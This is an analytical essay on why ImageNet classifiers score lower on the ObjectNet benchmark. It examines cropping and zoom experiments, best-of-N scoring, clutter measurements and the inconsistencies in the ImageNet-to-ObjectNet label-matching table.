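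He then trained three copies of ResNet-18, a small network already trained on ImageNet. One copy learned from full images, one from boxes, and one from objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. He trained each copy on 700 images and tested it on the other 300, prepared the same way.

| Training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full image | 66.9% |
| Box | 78% |
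| Cut-out object | 80.3% |

In this design, the full-image classifier was trained on whole scenes, so a switch from single objects in training to whole scenes in testing can't explain why it scored 11 points lower than the box classifier. However, 70 pictures per class may be too few for a network to learn which parts of a scene to ignore.

With 300 test images, chance could shift the difference between two of these scores by six or seven points in either direction. The 11-point advantage of boxes over full images is probably real, but the further 2.3 points for cut-out objects are a difference of only seven photographs and could easily be due to chance. Borji also adjusted the training settings to get the best test accuracy in each condition, which tends to make all three scores a little too high.

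Borji placed cut-out objects on a dark background but does not say whether he first cropped the image to the box, so the result cannot separate the effect of size from that of surroundings. If he did crop it, the object was the same size in the cropped and cut-out images, and removing the remaining background gained at most 2.3 points. If he left the object at its original size in the full frame, removing the surroundings gained 13.4 points without any enlargement, and this alone could account for the whole benefit of the boxes in this experiment.

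He also tested the three networks on rescaled versions of the 300 images. The network trained on cut-out objects was the most robust to changes in scale, followed by the one trained on boxes and then the one trained on full images. So a network's sensitivity to size may itself depend on how much background its training images contained, which would make it harder to treat the two causes as separate, additive amounts.

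In another experiment, Borji removed the background's influence while keeping the object the same size. He slightly altered pixels in very small images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes) to fool simple networks. When he erased the changes outside the object, the networks resisted the attack much better. This isolates the effect of the background, but these background changes were designed to cause errors, and an ordinary background, such as a kitchen behind a teapot, may do far less harm.

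### Cropping in ImageNet-A

The same problem arises with ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because ResNet classifiers got them wrong. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), by Li and colleagues, reports that accuracy improved significantly when the group isolated the main object with a detector or removed the background by hand. They attribute the errors to cluttered, unusual and large backgrounds. A large background leaves the object small because the classifier's input has a fixed size. The group accepts that the "huge gain" from cropping can therefore have more than one source.

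ImageNet-A is a poor guide to the size of the effect on ObjectNet. Its photographs were selected because classifiers had failed on them, so a standard ResNet-50 scores below 1%, and almost any change that alters its answers can only raise its accuracy. Barbu and colleagues did not select ObjectNet's photographs this way.

Removing the surroundings does not help every classifier. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained classifiers they tested, but not that of CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web. They say that CLIP needs some background and struggles with a single object in a tight crop. Borji warned against discarding context altogether, because people also use it to recognise objects.

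### A test that would separate the causes

Borji's boxes would allow a more direct test on ObjectNet itself. A tester could paint everything outside the box grey and then apply the standard centre crop. The example object would stay at 64 pixels, but the other objects and the room would be gone. Comparing the resulting score with the full-image score would measure the effect of the surroundings. Comparing it with the box-crop score would mostly measure the effect of size, if the tester kept the object's proportions the same in both.

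Training images rarely contain large blank regions, so the grey area would probably lower the classifier's score and make the surroundings seem less important than they are. Grey paint would also remove both the other objects and the background clues. To separate their effects, the tester would have to remove the other objects but keep the background, for example by photographing a teapot on a table before and after clearing away everything else on the table.

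Even with those measurements, researchers could disagree about which part of the gain comes from correcting an unfair test. Li and colleagues argue that pictures with several objects are unsuitable for testing a classifier's robustness, but that an ideal classifier should cope with unusual backgrounds and objects of any size. By this standard, errors caused by other objects in the picture are a fault of the test, while errors on small objects are a weakness of the classifier, though not the one Barbu and colleagues described.

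## How much can zooming recover without hand-drawn boxes?

Automatic zooming has recovered much less accuracy than Borji's hand-drawn boxes. Of the automatic methods for which Taesiri and colleagues report ObjectNet scores, none gained more than about 3 points, and several lowered accuracy. The study also counted how often at least one of many crops of a photograph produced the right answer. By this measure, ResNet-50's score rose from 36.18% to 69.60% with 36 crops per photograph and to 76.83% with 324, but picking out the successful crop requires already knowing the answer.

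### How the 324 crops are made

The software resizes the photograph so that its shorter side has a set length. It then divides the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and cuts out a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the center of each cell, called an anchor. If a square extends past the edge of the photograph, the software fills the rest with black. Taesiri and colleagues used 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels, which with nine anchors each gives 324 crops.

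Of the 36 lengths, 26 are above 224 pixels and count as zooming in, while nine are below it and count as zooming out. At the longest, 1,024 pixels, each crop of a 9:16 phone photograph shows less than 3% of the scene. At the shortest, 10 pixels, the entire photograph fills only a tiny area of a black square.

The group ran six classifiers on every crop. Five were trained on ImageNet, and the sixth was CLIP. The ImageNet five included ViT-B/32, a transformer, which is a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The table gives each classifier's top-1 accuracy with the standard centre crop and its best-of-N accuracy, the share of photographs it classifies correctly in at least one of N crops.

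| Classifier | ObjectNet, one crop | ObjectNet, best of 36 | ObjectNet, best of 324 | ImageNet, one crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.23% | 49.17% | 59.65% | 56.16% |
| VGG-16 | 28.32% | 62.94% | 71.85% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 27.59% | 63.08% | 71.44% | 69.45% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.18% | 69.60% | 76.83% | 75.75% |
| ViT-B/32 | 30.89% | 70.30% | 79.28% | 75.75% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.32% | 89.59% | 93.13% | 75.03% |
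| Random guessing | 0.9% | 31.85% | 100% | 0.1% |

All five ImageNet-trained classifiers were less accurate with 36 tries at each ObjectNet photograph than with one try at each ImageNet photograph. With 324 tries, their ObjectNet accuracy was 0.5 to 3.5 points higher than their single-try ImageNet accuracy.

### Why best-of-N accuracy flatters a classifier

Each extra crop gives a classifier another chance to be right by accident. A program that guessed at random among the 113 overlap classes, never repeating a guess, would name the object within 36 tries about 32% of the time and within 324 tries every time. If it could repeat guesses, the rates would be about 27% and 94%. Luck helps a trained classifier less than this because it often gives the same answer for many crops of a photograph.

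Taesiri and colleagues argue that the 36 crops themselves matter because the scores are far higher than random guessing would produce. The argument is convincing for ImageNet, where ResNet-50 reached 94.46% and 36 random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the correct label only 3.6% of the time. It is weaker for ObjectNet, where AlexNet's 49.17% is only 17 points above chance.

The group also used the correct labels of the test photographs to choose the 36 crops. For each classifier and dataset separately, it began with the crop position and size that gave the most correct answers, then repeatedly added the one that corrected the most photographs still misclassified, until it had 36. It used the labels again to decide which of the 36 crops counted for each photograph.

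An experiment on ImageNet gives an idea of how much repeated tries can raise accuracy. It used ImageNet's bounding boxes to cover the main objects, leaving only the backgrounds. With the standard crop, ResNet-50 named the missing object in 6.18% of the pictures. When a correct answer on any of roughly 200 crops counted, the figure rose to 30.30%. Some backgrounds do suggest their object, but much of that increase is probably luck.

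Zooming out may have produced some correct answers for the wrong reason on ObjectNet too. The paper shows four ObjectNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly only after zooming out: a water bottle, a monitor, an envelope and a mobile phone. In three of them, the crop that ResNet-50 classified correctly had shrunk the photograph to 48 pixels wide. A small upright rectangle on a black background looks rather like an envelope or a phone, whatever the photograph shows, so the network may have been classifying the outline of the photograph rather than the object in it. This can't have affected ResNet-50's total much, since only 2.16% of the photographs depended on zooming out.

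Small changes in cropping can also change a classifier's answer. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) reports that CLIP gave the same answer on ten random crops of an image for only about 60% of images, though every crop was at least 90% as wide as the original. Best-of-N scoring gives full credit when a classifier's answers switch between right and wrong.

### Does zooming narrow the gap to ImageNet?

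With one crop, ResNet-50 scored 39.6 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The gap was 24.9 points with the best of 36 crops and 20.0 with the best of 324. These reductions of about 15 and 20 points may not all come from better framing.

The ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes, while the ObjectNet score covers only the 113 overlap classes, which are slightly harder, so the starting gap of 39.6 is probably a little too large. The bigger problem is that 36 guesses are much more likely to include the right class by chance when there are 113 classes than when there are 1,000.

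A crude correction assumes that the classifier really recognises some photographs and guesses at random on the rest:

*share recognised = (accuracy − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate)*

This correction gives ResNet-50 about 55.4% on ObjectNet and 94.3% on ImageNet for the best of 36 crops, a gap of 38.9 points. With one crop, the corrected gap is 40.1 points, so zooming would have narrowed it by only about 1 point. The correction is surely too large, because the classifier's wrong answers are far less varied than random guesses. Better framing probably narrows the gap by between 1 and 15 points, and best-of-N scores can't give a more precise estimate.

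Zooming also fixed a smaller share of the errors on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The best of 36 crops removed 77% of ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet but only 52% on ObjectNet, even though a lucky guess was more likely on ObjectNet. If small or badly framed objects were the main difference between the datasets, we would expect zooming to fix a larger share of the errors on ObjectNet.

Taesiri and colleagues used the crops to explore whether image classifiers have improved since AlexNet largely by getting better at finding the right part of the picture. The ImageNet results fit this idea. ResNet-50's lead over AlexNet fell from 19.6 points with one crop to 6.8 with the best of 324, although some narrowing is inevitable as both approach 100%. On ObjectNet, the lead fell only from 22.0 to 17.2 points, which suggests that most of this lead comes from recognising the objects better. The group likewise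 concludes that datasets such as ObjectNet call for better recognition as well as zooming.

### Most of the objects are in the middle

The group scored each anchor separately to find out where the useful parts of the photographs were, counting a photograph as correct if the model classified it correctly at any of the sizes tried at that anchor. ResNet-50 reached 69.30% at the centre of ObjectNet's photographs, about 62% at the left and right, and 47 to 50% along the top and bottom. On ImageNet, scored with revised labels that allow several correct answers, every anchor was within about 2 points of the centre.

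The group attributes this centre bias to the tall format of phone photographs. The format does explain why the top and bottom do worse than the sides. Take the example from the previous section, a 64-pixel object in the middle of a photograph that the software has shrunk to 256 by 455 pixels. The left anchor is 85 pixels from the centre and the top anchor is 152. A crop extends 112 pixels from its anchor, so the left-hand crop still contains nearly all of the object and the top one misses it completely. (The top anchors do as well as they do partly because a zoomed-out crop can include the middle of the photograph from any anchor.)

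But the format alone would not create a centre bias, because if the objects were spread evenly over the height of the photographs, the top and bottom crops would contain them about as often as the centre crop. The app's on-screen block, which workers used to line up each object, probably kept most objects near the middle. The anchor scores support Barbu and colleagues' description of the objects as highly centralised, a point that Borji's complaint about clutter did not settle.

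Taesiri and colleagues point out that, because of this bias, a new classifier could score higher on ObjectNet by focusing on the middle of the image, without getting better at unusual poses. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites this result and measures how strongly each ImageNet class favours central positions and particular object sizes.

### One fixed zoom for every photograph

The centre bias also allows a very simple remedy, which is to zoom in on the middle of every photograph by the same amount. This needs no box or label, and the classifier gets only one try, so it avoids best-of-N's problem with lucky guesses. Of the group's experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of better framing alone on an ordinary classifier.

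The group tried 11 settings, resizing the shorter side to between 128 and 448 pixels (256 is standard) and then keeping the middle 224 by 224. At 448, the example object is 112 pixels across instead of 64 and fills a quarter of the input instead of 8%. However, the crop shows only the middle 14% of the photograph, so it leaves out objects far from the centre.

All five ImageNet-trained classifiers improved consistently as the zoom increased. The group plotted these gains without giving ObjectNet figures in the text, so they can't be compared precisely with the 10 to 15 points gained from boxes. A second chart covers 19 ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 random ObjectNet photographs, and the group reports that nearly all of its models benefited from zooming. The group does give numbers for ImageNet-A, where a fixed zoom raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, but that dataset is a poor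 guide to ObjectNet.

Taking the best gain from the ObjectNet curves means choosing the zoom by its test score. A fairer procedure would choose the zoom using a few hundred ObjectNet photographs and measure the gain on the rest. ImageNet would also need its own best zoom, because one that suits ObjectNet's objects might crop ImageNet's larger ones and shrink the gap by lowering the ImageNet score.

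Unlike the other models, CLIP lost accuracy whether Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in or out from the standard setting. They suggest that CLIP already does something like zooming internally and also needs some background. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) later found that a bias towards the centre of the image is widespread across CLIP variants. This bias would leave CLIP with less to gain from a centre crop, but it does not explain why its accuracy fell.

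CLIP could still benefit from framing each photograph differently. Its best-of-36 score is 23 points above its one-crop score. Some of that gap must be luck, but some presumably comes from photographs where a different crop helped. The right crop seems to vary too much between photographs for any single setting to work.

### How much clutter is there?

The group found CLIP's result surprising because ObjectNet has more distracting objects than ImageNet, and cropping to the centre should remove them. It had counted these objects with OWL-ViT, a detector that looks for objects from a list of names, in this case 1,203 everyday things. The group compared only the classes that the two datasets share, and ran the count with the detector's confidence threshold at 0.05 and again at 0.1.

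ObjectNet's photographs tended to contain more objects than ImageNet's in both counts, with p-values of 0.018 and 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 to 4% of the time. For ImageNet-A, the p-values were below 10⁻²⁰⁰. With thousands of photographs in each set, even a modest difference in clutter should have produced a tiny p-value, so ObjectNet's photographs probably contain only slightly more objects than ImageNet's. The thresholds were also low enough to include many doubtful detections.

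Borji's argument lacked this measurement, which gives it only weak support. The paper still calls ObjectNet's cluttered backgrounds "a major reason for misclassification". It cites its zoom results, but those cannot separate the effect of clutter from the effect of object size.

### Letting software choose the crop

A usable system has to choose an answer from the crops without knowing the correct label. Taesiri and colleagues tried either taking the prediction from the crop with the highest confidence or averaging the predictions over all crops. They used only zoomed-in crops that had proved useful on ImageNet, to avoid tuning on ObjectNet.

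| Classifier | ObjectNet, one crop | Most confident crop | Average over crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.23% | 14.91% | 11.80% |
| VGG-16 | 28.32% | 26.96% | 26.15% |
| ResNet-18 | 27.59% | 28.21% | 25.92% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.18% | 34.56% | 34.22% |
| ViT-B/32 | 30.89% | 32.88% | 33.92% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.32% | 60.20% | 58.10% |

Combining zoomed-in crops raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on ObjectNet by 2 to 3 points, but it lowered ResNet-50's by about 2 points under either rule and CLIP's by 6 to 8. The claim in the paper's main text that combining crops raises accuracy is therefore true only of ViT-B/32. The centre bias is a likely reason for the losses, since many crops come from the top and bottom of the photograph and contain only floor or wall, yet their predictions count as much as the others.

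The network's confidence is a poor guide to the right crop. The paper shows ResNet-50's answers for all nine crops, at one zoom setting, of four ObjectNet photographs that the network could classify only after zooming in. In all four, the most confident answer was wrong. For a sweatshirt, the centre crop gave "paper towel" with 94% confidence, while the one correct crop, in the bottom right corner, gave "sweatshirt" with under 20%. Best-of-N scoring counts this photograph as a success, but a program that chose the most confident answer would have answered "paper towel".

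The group had more success with MEMO, an existing method that briefly retrains the network on each test photograph without needing a label. It makes 16 altered copies of the photograph, averages the network's predictions for them, and adjusts the network so that the average favours one answer more clearly. The adjusted network then classifies the original photograph. The standard version of MEMO makes the copies by distorting shapes and colours, but the group used random zoomed-in crops instead.

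With the crops, the accuracy of a slightly different ResNet-50 on ObjectNet rose from 35.92% to 38.85%. The standard distortions had already brought it to 38.38%, so the zooming itself contributed little. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 76.13% to 77.50%, so the gap between the two datasets narrowed by about 1.6 points. For two other versions of ResNet-50, the gap narrowed by 1.3 and 2.4 points. Each ObjectNet photograph took over a second to process.

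Later work on automatic cropping has had the same problem. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) used software to find the most prominent object in each test image, cropped it at several sizes and kept the most confident answer. The classifiers improved slightly on every dataset, but they had learned each class from only a few examples, which is a different task from the ObjectNet test. The paper names two causes of failure: a background that resembles a wrong class, and software that picks out the wrong object. The second could often happen with ObjectNet images, such as the one of the teapot on the table.

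Even accurate boxes don't always help. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) tested Gemma 4, a Google model that handles both images and text, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and on crops around the objects in them. Its accuracy was 75.41% on the full images and 81.69% when an image counted as correct if the model classified any of its crops correctly. Using only the crop from the largest box lowered accuracy to 69.76%.

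If Borji's older classifiers also do worse on cropped ImageNet images, his estimate of the remaining gap is too high. A test by Taesiri and colleagues hints that they might. When they masked everything outside ImageNet's boxes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.75% to 68.02%. Cropping to the boxes, unlike masking, would have enlarged the objects, which could have offset some of that loss.

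## How are ImageNet's 1,000 labels matched to ObjectNet's classes, and how much does the matching cost?

A table matches each of the 113 overlap classes to between one and three ImageNet classes, and a classifier's answer counts as correct if it is among them. Some of the matches are poor: the table lists only "digital watch" for a watch and only "pop bottle" for a pop can. Neither Barbu and colleagues nor Borji published a measurement of how much this lowers accuracy. By a rough calculation, poor matches lower ResNet-152's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and the choice of scoring rule may matter as much or more. Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet's own labels, which makes the table unnecessary. Accuracy rose from 29% to 50%, still about 20 points below its level on ImageNet.

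### The table

ImageNet has no "helmet" class, only "football helmet" and "crash helmet", so the tester has to decide whether either answer is right for a photograph that ObjectNet labels "helmet".

Borji's *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* contains a complete table of these decisions, probably the one distributed with ObjectNet, although the repository does not give its origin. Of the 113 overlap classes, 104 correspond to a single ImageNet class. The other nine (alarm clocks, bicycles, chairs, helmets, pens, skirts, cameras, ties and wheels) correspond to two or three each. The table uses 125 ImageNet classes, so the remaining 875, including every animal, are never a correct answer.

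Deciding which classes overlap takes judgement, and the table does it inconsistently. It includes ObjectNet's chairs, matching them to ImageNet's barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs, but leaves out hats and boots, although ImageNet has "cowboy hat", "sombrero" and "cowboy boot". It matches ObjectNet's French presses to "espresso maker" and leaves out ObjectNet's coffee machines, which look like a better match.

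Some entries also leave out answers that a person might accept. "Wall clock" is counted as wrong for an alarm clock, "coffeepot" for a French press, and "notebook computer" for an open laptop. The last case is partly due to ImageNet's own classes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that a few pairs of ImageNet classes are essentially duplicates, with no visible difference between their pictures. Such pairs probably add little to the accuracy gap, because a classifier that confuses laptops with notebooks also makes errors on ImageNet.

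Matching names automatically would not have avoided these problems. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes a similar table for DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. The researchers first compared the class names as text, then had to correct the results by hand. For example, the name of ImageNet's orangutan class does not contain the word "monkey", so they added the class to DomainNet's monkeys manually.

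### Four ways to score the same answer

Even with a perfect table, the tester needs a rule for turning 1,000 outputs into one answer. A classifier gives each class a score, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1.

Suppose a photograph shows a helmet on a shelf, and the classifier's confidences are 0.32 for bookcase, 0.25 for teapot, 0.22 for crash helmet and 0.18 for football helmet. The other 996 classes share the remaining 0.03. Of these four labels, only bookcase is missing from the table.

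| Scoring rule | Winning answer | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first of all 1,000 guesses and accept it if it is a mapped class for the label | Bookcase, 0.32 | Wrong |
| Ignore the 875 unmapped classes, then take the first guess | Teapot, 0.25 | Wrong |
| Ignore unmapped classes and give each ObjectNet class the highest confidence among its ImageNet classes (pooling by maximum) | Teapot, 0.25, ahead of helmet, 0.22 | Wrong |
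| Ignore unmapped classes and give each ObjectNet class the total confidence of its ImageNet classes (pooling by sum) | Helmet, 0.40 | Right |

Only pooling by sum gives the right answer, because the classifier assigned more confidence to helmets than to anything else but split it between two classes.

Pooling by maximum always gives the same first guess as ignoring the unmapped classes, so the two methods differ only in top-5 accuracy. Without pooling, three kinds of chair can take up three of the five guesses instead of one.

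Pooling by sum is sound when the confidences are reliable, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so the probabilities that it shows one kind of helmet or the other can be added. But it favours classes with many entries, since a little confidence in each adds up. This could matter a great deal on DomainNet, where "dog" corresponds to 132 ImageNet classes and "bird" to 39. The DomainNet group considered pooling by maximum, which it says Taori and colleagues had used for two test sets taken from video.

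On ObjectNet, no class has more than three entries, so the choice between maximum and sum can have only a limited effect. The nine classes with several entries contain 1,313 of the 18,574 photographs, or 7.1%. Switching from maximum to sum raises the confidence of only these nine classes, so it can make correct predictions wrong on photographs of the other 104 classes but can't fix any errors there. If the classifier already gets 29% of the 1,313 photographs right, the switch can add at most about 5 points to overall accuracy, and only if divided confidence caused every error on the rest. The real gain is probably much smaller.

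Ignoring the unmapped classes can affect any photograph. It never makes a right answer wrong, because a right answer that ranks first among 1,000 classes also ranks first among the 125 that remain. It corrects a wrong answer whenever every class ranked above the right one is unmapped, as when the right answer, crash helmet, ranks second to bookcase.

One argument for the rule is that the bookcase may really be in the picture, in which case the classifier was marked wrong for identifying an object that ObjectNet's table leaves out. But the rule also limits the possible answers to 113 household objects, which makes a correct guess by chance about nine times as likely. Someone using the classifier on ordinary photographs couldn't limit the answers this way.

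A fair comparison must also apply the same rule to ImageNet, where ignoring classes would raise accuracy too. If ignoring classes corrected one error in ten on both datasets, ResNet-152 would gain about 7 points on ObjectNet, where it was wrong on 71% of photographs, and about 3 on ImageNet, where it was wrong on roughly 26 to 31%. The gap would then shrink by about 4 points. One in ten is only an illustrative figure, and the true share of corrected errors could be quite different.

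The gain from ignoring unmapped classes would also overlap with the gain from Borji's boxes, because both methods can correct the same photograph. Cropping to the helmet removes the bookcase from the picture, and ignoring unmapped classes removes "bookcase" from the possible answers. Adding the two gains would count such photographs twice.

### Which rule did the testers use?

The ObjectNet paper does not specify how it converted the classifiers' 1,000 outputs into the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet. One result suggests that the classifiers could choose any of the 1,000 labels, at least on ImageNet's photographs: Barbu and colleagues found the overlapping classes slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. If the classifiers had chosen among only the mapped classes, the overlapping classes should have looked easier, unless household objects are very hard to classify.

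Borji's scripts take each model's top guess among all 1,000 labels and check it against the table. If Barbu and colleagues ignored unmapped classes on ObjectNet, this difference in scoring would help explain why Borji's scores on full photographs were lower than theirs. Otherwise, something else must explain the gap, such as how he resized the pictures.

The check in Borji's code is also looser than the table. It accepts an answer if the ImageNet label appears anywhere in the table entry. It therefore accepts "cup" for a measuring cup, "plate" for a plate rack, "bee" for a beer bottle, and "ski" for a frying pan, because that entry includes "skillet". Few classifiers will mistake a beer bottle for a bee, so the effect on the totals is probably tiny. It should also be similar for boxes and full photographs, which would leave the gain from cropping almost unchanged.

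Scores reported by Taesiri and colleagues also suggest that the details of the test matter. With an ordinary centre crop, their ResNet-50 scored about 7 points higher on ObjectNet than the larger ResNet-152 did in the ObjectNet paper, although the larger network normally does better. They calculated the accuracy of random guessing as one in 113, which suggests that their classifiers chose only among ObjectNet's classes. That could explain some of the difference, as could differences in preprocessing or training.

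A later competition, the ObjectNet Challenge, gave entrants software that included the conversion. Its *Creating your Docker image from the PyTorch template* describes a script that by default applies softmax and then converts ImageNet predictions into ObjectNet predictions. The instructions do not specify whether or how the script pools classes. Entrants could switch the conversion off, for example if their classifier already predicted ObjectNet classes.

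### Same word, different object

No scoring rule can help if the table matches an ObjectNet class to an ImageNet class with a different meaning. "Plate" is the clearest example. ImageNet's class list puts most manufactured objects in one long alphabetical run from "abacus" to "yurt". A dinner plate would belong between "plastic bag" and "plate rack", but "plate" appears later, between "menu" and "guacamole", at the start of the food classes. It therefore almost certainly means a plate of food, whereas ObjectNet's class means the dish itself. A classifier that learned "plate" from pictures of served meals may have no suitable label for an empty plate in any orientation.

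"Cup" has the same problem. ImageNet lists it between "espresso" and "eggnog" instead of alphabetically among the objects, so the class seems to mean a drink. But the table matches it to ObjectNet's drinking cups. This mismatch may matter less, because pictures of a drink usually show the container.

Other ImageNet classes cover only part of the ObjectNet class, or a similar object instead. The table below lists the 15 overlap classes whose matches look worst from their names alone. The selection is subjective, and a stricter reader could add more classes.

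| ObjectNet class | Accepted ImageNet classes | Photographs | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | Plate | 187 | Apparently a served meal |
| Drinking cup | Cup | 159 | Apparently a drink |
| French press | Espresso maker | 107 | Different device |
| Pop can | Pop bottle | 141 | Different container |
| Chair | Barber, folding and rocking chairs | 220 | No ordinary dining or office chairs |
| Bench | Park bench | 132 | No indoor benches |
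| Bread loaf | French loaf | 221 | One kind of loaf |
| Watch | Digital watch | 158 | No watches with hands |
| Winter glove | Mitten | 144 | No separate fingers |
| Sweater | Sweatshirt | 161 | Similar garment |
| Stuffed animal | Teddy bear | 191 | One kind of animal |
| Men's dress shoe | Loafer | 168 | No laced shoes |
| Basket | Shopping basket | 181 | One kind of basket |
| Skirt | Hoopskirt, miniskirt, overskirt | 110 | No plain long skirts |
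| Camera | Polaroid and reflex cameras | 108 | No compact cameras |

The chairs in the workers' homes must include many ordinary dining chairs, which have no ImageNet class, and the benches are unlikely to be park benches.

Poor matches like these widen the gap because they lower only the ObjectNet score. ImageNet's "park bench" label fits its own photographs but not an ObjectNet photograph of a bench at the end of a bed, so a classifier can do well on ImageNet's benches and fail on ObjectNet's. The mismatch would remain even if every object in ObjectNet were upright and in its usual room.

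### Do the poorly matched classes score worse?

In the examples that Barbu and colleagues give, classes without a close equivalent in ImageNet mostly score lower. They name three classes on which ResNet-152's accuracy is under 5%, and two of these, plates and French presses, are in the table above. The three classes they name as scoring 60 to 80% (plungers, safety pins and drills) all have a close equivalent in ImageNet.

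The third low-scoring class is the pitcher, which has a good match in ImageNet's "pitcher, ewer". The classifier may have labelled the pitchers "water jug" or "whiskey jug", which are not counted as correct in the table, or it may have failed to recognise them.

Borji's early run of AlexNet on boxed objects allows a slightly broader comparison. It covers 26 classes, one of which had only three photographs at the time. Five of the other 25 are in the table above:

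- benches: 0% top-1 accuracy, 3.0% top-5
- loaves of bread: 2.3% and 6.3%
- French presses: 2.8% and 14.0%
- baskets: 5.5% and 23.8%
- chairs: 18.6% and 41.8%

AlexNet's average top-1 accuracy on these five classes is 5.8%, compared with 16.7% on the other 20. Five classes are too few to establish the size of the difference, and there are exceptions in both directions. AlexNet did better on chairs than on many well-matched classes, perhaps because an ordinary chair looks enough like a folding chair. It did badly on candles, although ImageNet has a candle class.

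The 15 classes contain 2,388 photographs, or about 13% of the total. If ResNet-152 got all of them wrong, it must have scored about 33% on the rest to reach 29% overall (29 ÷ 0.87). Better label matches that raised the 15 classes to that level would add roughly 4 points to its overall accuracy. If it instead scored about a third as well on the 15 classes as on the others, as AlexNet did, the gain would be closer to 3 points.

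The estimate assumes that plates, chairs and the other poorly matched classes would be about as easy to classify as the average class if their labels fit. It also leaves out milder mismatches, such as "table lamp" for desk lamps and "gown" for dresses, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. Even so, poor matches among these 15 classes could explain only about a tenth of a gap of 40 to 45 points.

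The accuracy lost to label matching could be measured directly without using ObjectNet's photographs. The DomainNet group checked its matching table by running a classifier on ordinary photographs and seeing whether the converted predictions fell in the expected classes. A tester could do the same with web pictures of household objects in their usual positions. If ResNet-152 recognised hammers and bananas in these pictures but failed on empty plates and dining chairs, unusual poses could not explain the failures.

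### Retraining the last layer on ObjectNet's labels

Barbu and colleagues, who created ObjectNet, ran a further training experiment that provides another check on the effect of label matching. They used some of ObjectNet's photographs to retrain only the last layer of ResNet-152, which converts the network's description of an image into a score for each class. The retrained layer learns classes such as "chair" and "plate" from ObjectNet's own examples, so it needs no table to match labels and cannot give an answer that has no matching ObjectNet class.

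| ObjectNet photographs per class used in training | Top-1 accuracy, 113 overlap classes | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

There is no starting figure for all 313 classes because the original network has no outputs for most of them.

With 64 photographs per class, accuracy on the overlap classes rose by 21 points. It is tempting to treat this as the most that the table could have cost, but three effects are mixed together:

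*gain from retraining = cost of the table and scoring rule + gain from getting used to ObjectNet's photographs − loss from having few examples*

Adapting to the photographs could mean learning how a plate looks from below, how small objects look in a phone picture, or which objects workers tend to hold in their hands. This effect makes the 21 points an overestimate of the accuracy lost because of the table. The shortage of examples has the opposite effect. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, 20 times as many as the retrained layer received. If the shortage lowered accuracy by more than the adaptation raised it, the table could have reduced accuracy by more than 21 points. This seems unlikely, because the estimate for the poorest matches is only 3 to 4 points, but the experiment does not rule it out.

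The result is better evidence about the part of the drop that the table doesn't explain. The retrained classifier reached 50% on ObjectNet, still 19 to 24 points below its ImageNet accuracy of roughly 69 to 74%. If bad matches and scoring had caused the whole drop, replacing the labels should have closed most of that gap. More examples would probably have helped a little, but the improvement was slowing well short of 70%. Doubling the examples from 8 to 16 added 6 points, while quadrupling them from 16 to 64 added only 5.

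The group could have strengthened its argument by retraining the same layer, as a control, on 64 ImageNet photographs from each overlap class and testing it on other ImageNet photographs. A score near 70% would have shown that 64 examples per class are enough, while a much lower score would have meant that part of the remaining gap came from having too few training examples.

Barbu and colleagues instead used the experiment to argue that ObjectNet's difficulty does not come from peculiarities that a classifier could quickly learn. They reported that training on 8 images per class raised accuracy by only 10 points on ObjectNet's overlap classes, compared with about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets surveyed by Kornblith and colleagues.

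The two gains have different starting points. ResNet-152 had already learned most of the overlap classes from more than a thousand ImageNet pictures each, so it had less to learn from 8 more. In the survey, the classifiers were learning the classes of a new dataset. The run with all 313 classes is a closer comparison, since most of those classes were new to the network. In that run, 8 photographs per class raised accuracy from the 0.3% expected from random guessing to 23%. This gain of about 23 points is still smaller than the survey's 37, but the gap is narrower than with the 10-point gain on the overlap classes. ObjectNet's large number of classes also makes the task harder.

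Retraining the last layer also leaves several possible causes of the drop in place. New labels cannot recover detail that the earlier layers never captured, so a classifier would improve slowly whether the problem was small objects or strange poses. Either could account for the 19 to 24 points that remain.

The paper gives only overall averages, but accuracy for each class before and after retraining would show more clearly how much the table mattered. Plates, benches and French presses should have improved far more than hammers and bananas if the new labels were mainly repairing bad matches, while the gains should have been more even if the network was mainly getting used to ObjectNet's style of photograph.

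## How many ObjectNet images are mislabelled, ambiguous or hard for people?

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for ObjectNet's labels, but people recognise most of its objects. In a small pilot, annotators named the labelled object about 95% of the time, and in a later laboratory study people were nearly 100% accurate on clear, cropped photographs. Neither test made people choose between ObjectNet's most similar classes, so a fair guess for the maximum accuracy on box crops is 90 to 95%. If so, bad photographs account for at most about 5 points of the gap.

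### The 95% figure

Barbu and colleagues call the 95% figure preliminary. It comes from seven annotators who said which objects were present in a scene. The paper does not report how many photographs the annotators saw, or how the researchers decided whether the answers matched ObjectNet's labels.

Annotators in the pilot could give several names, so an answer such as "table, teapot, mug" was right if any of the three was the label. This made the pilot easier than a test that allows only one name. But the annotators had no list of classes to choose from, so in that respect their task was harder than a classifier's.

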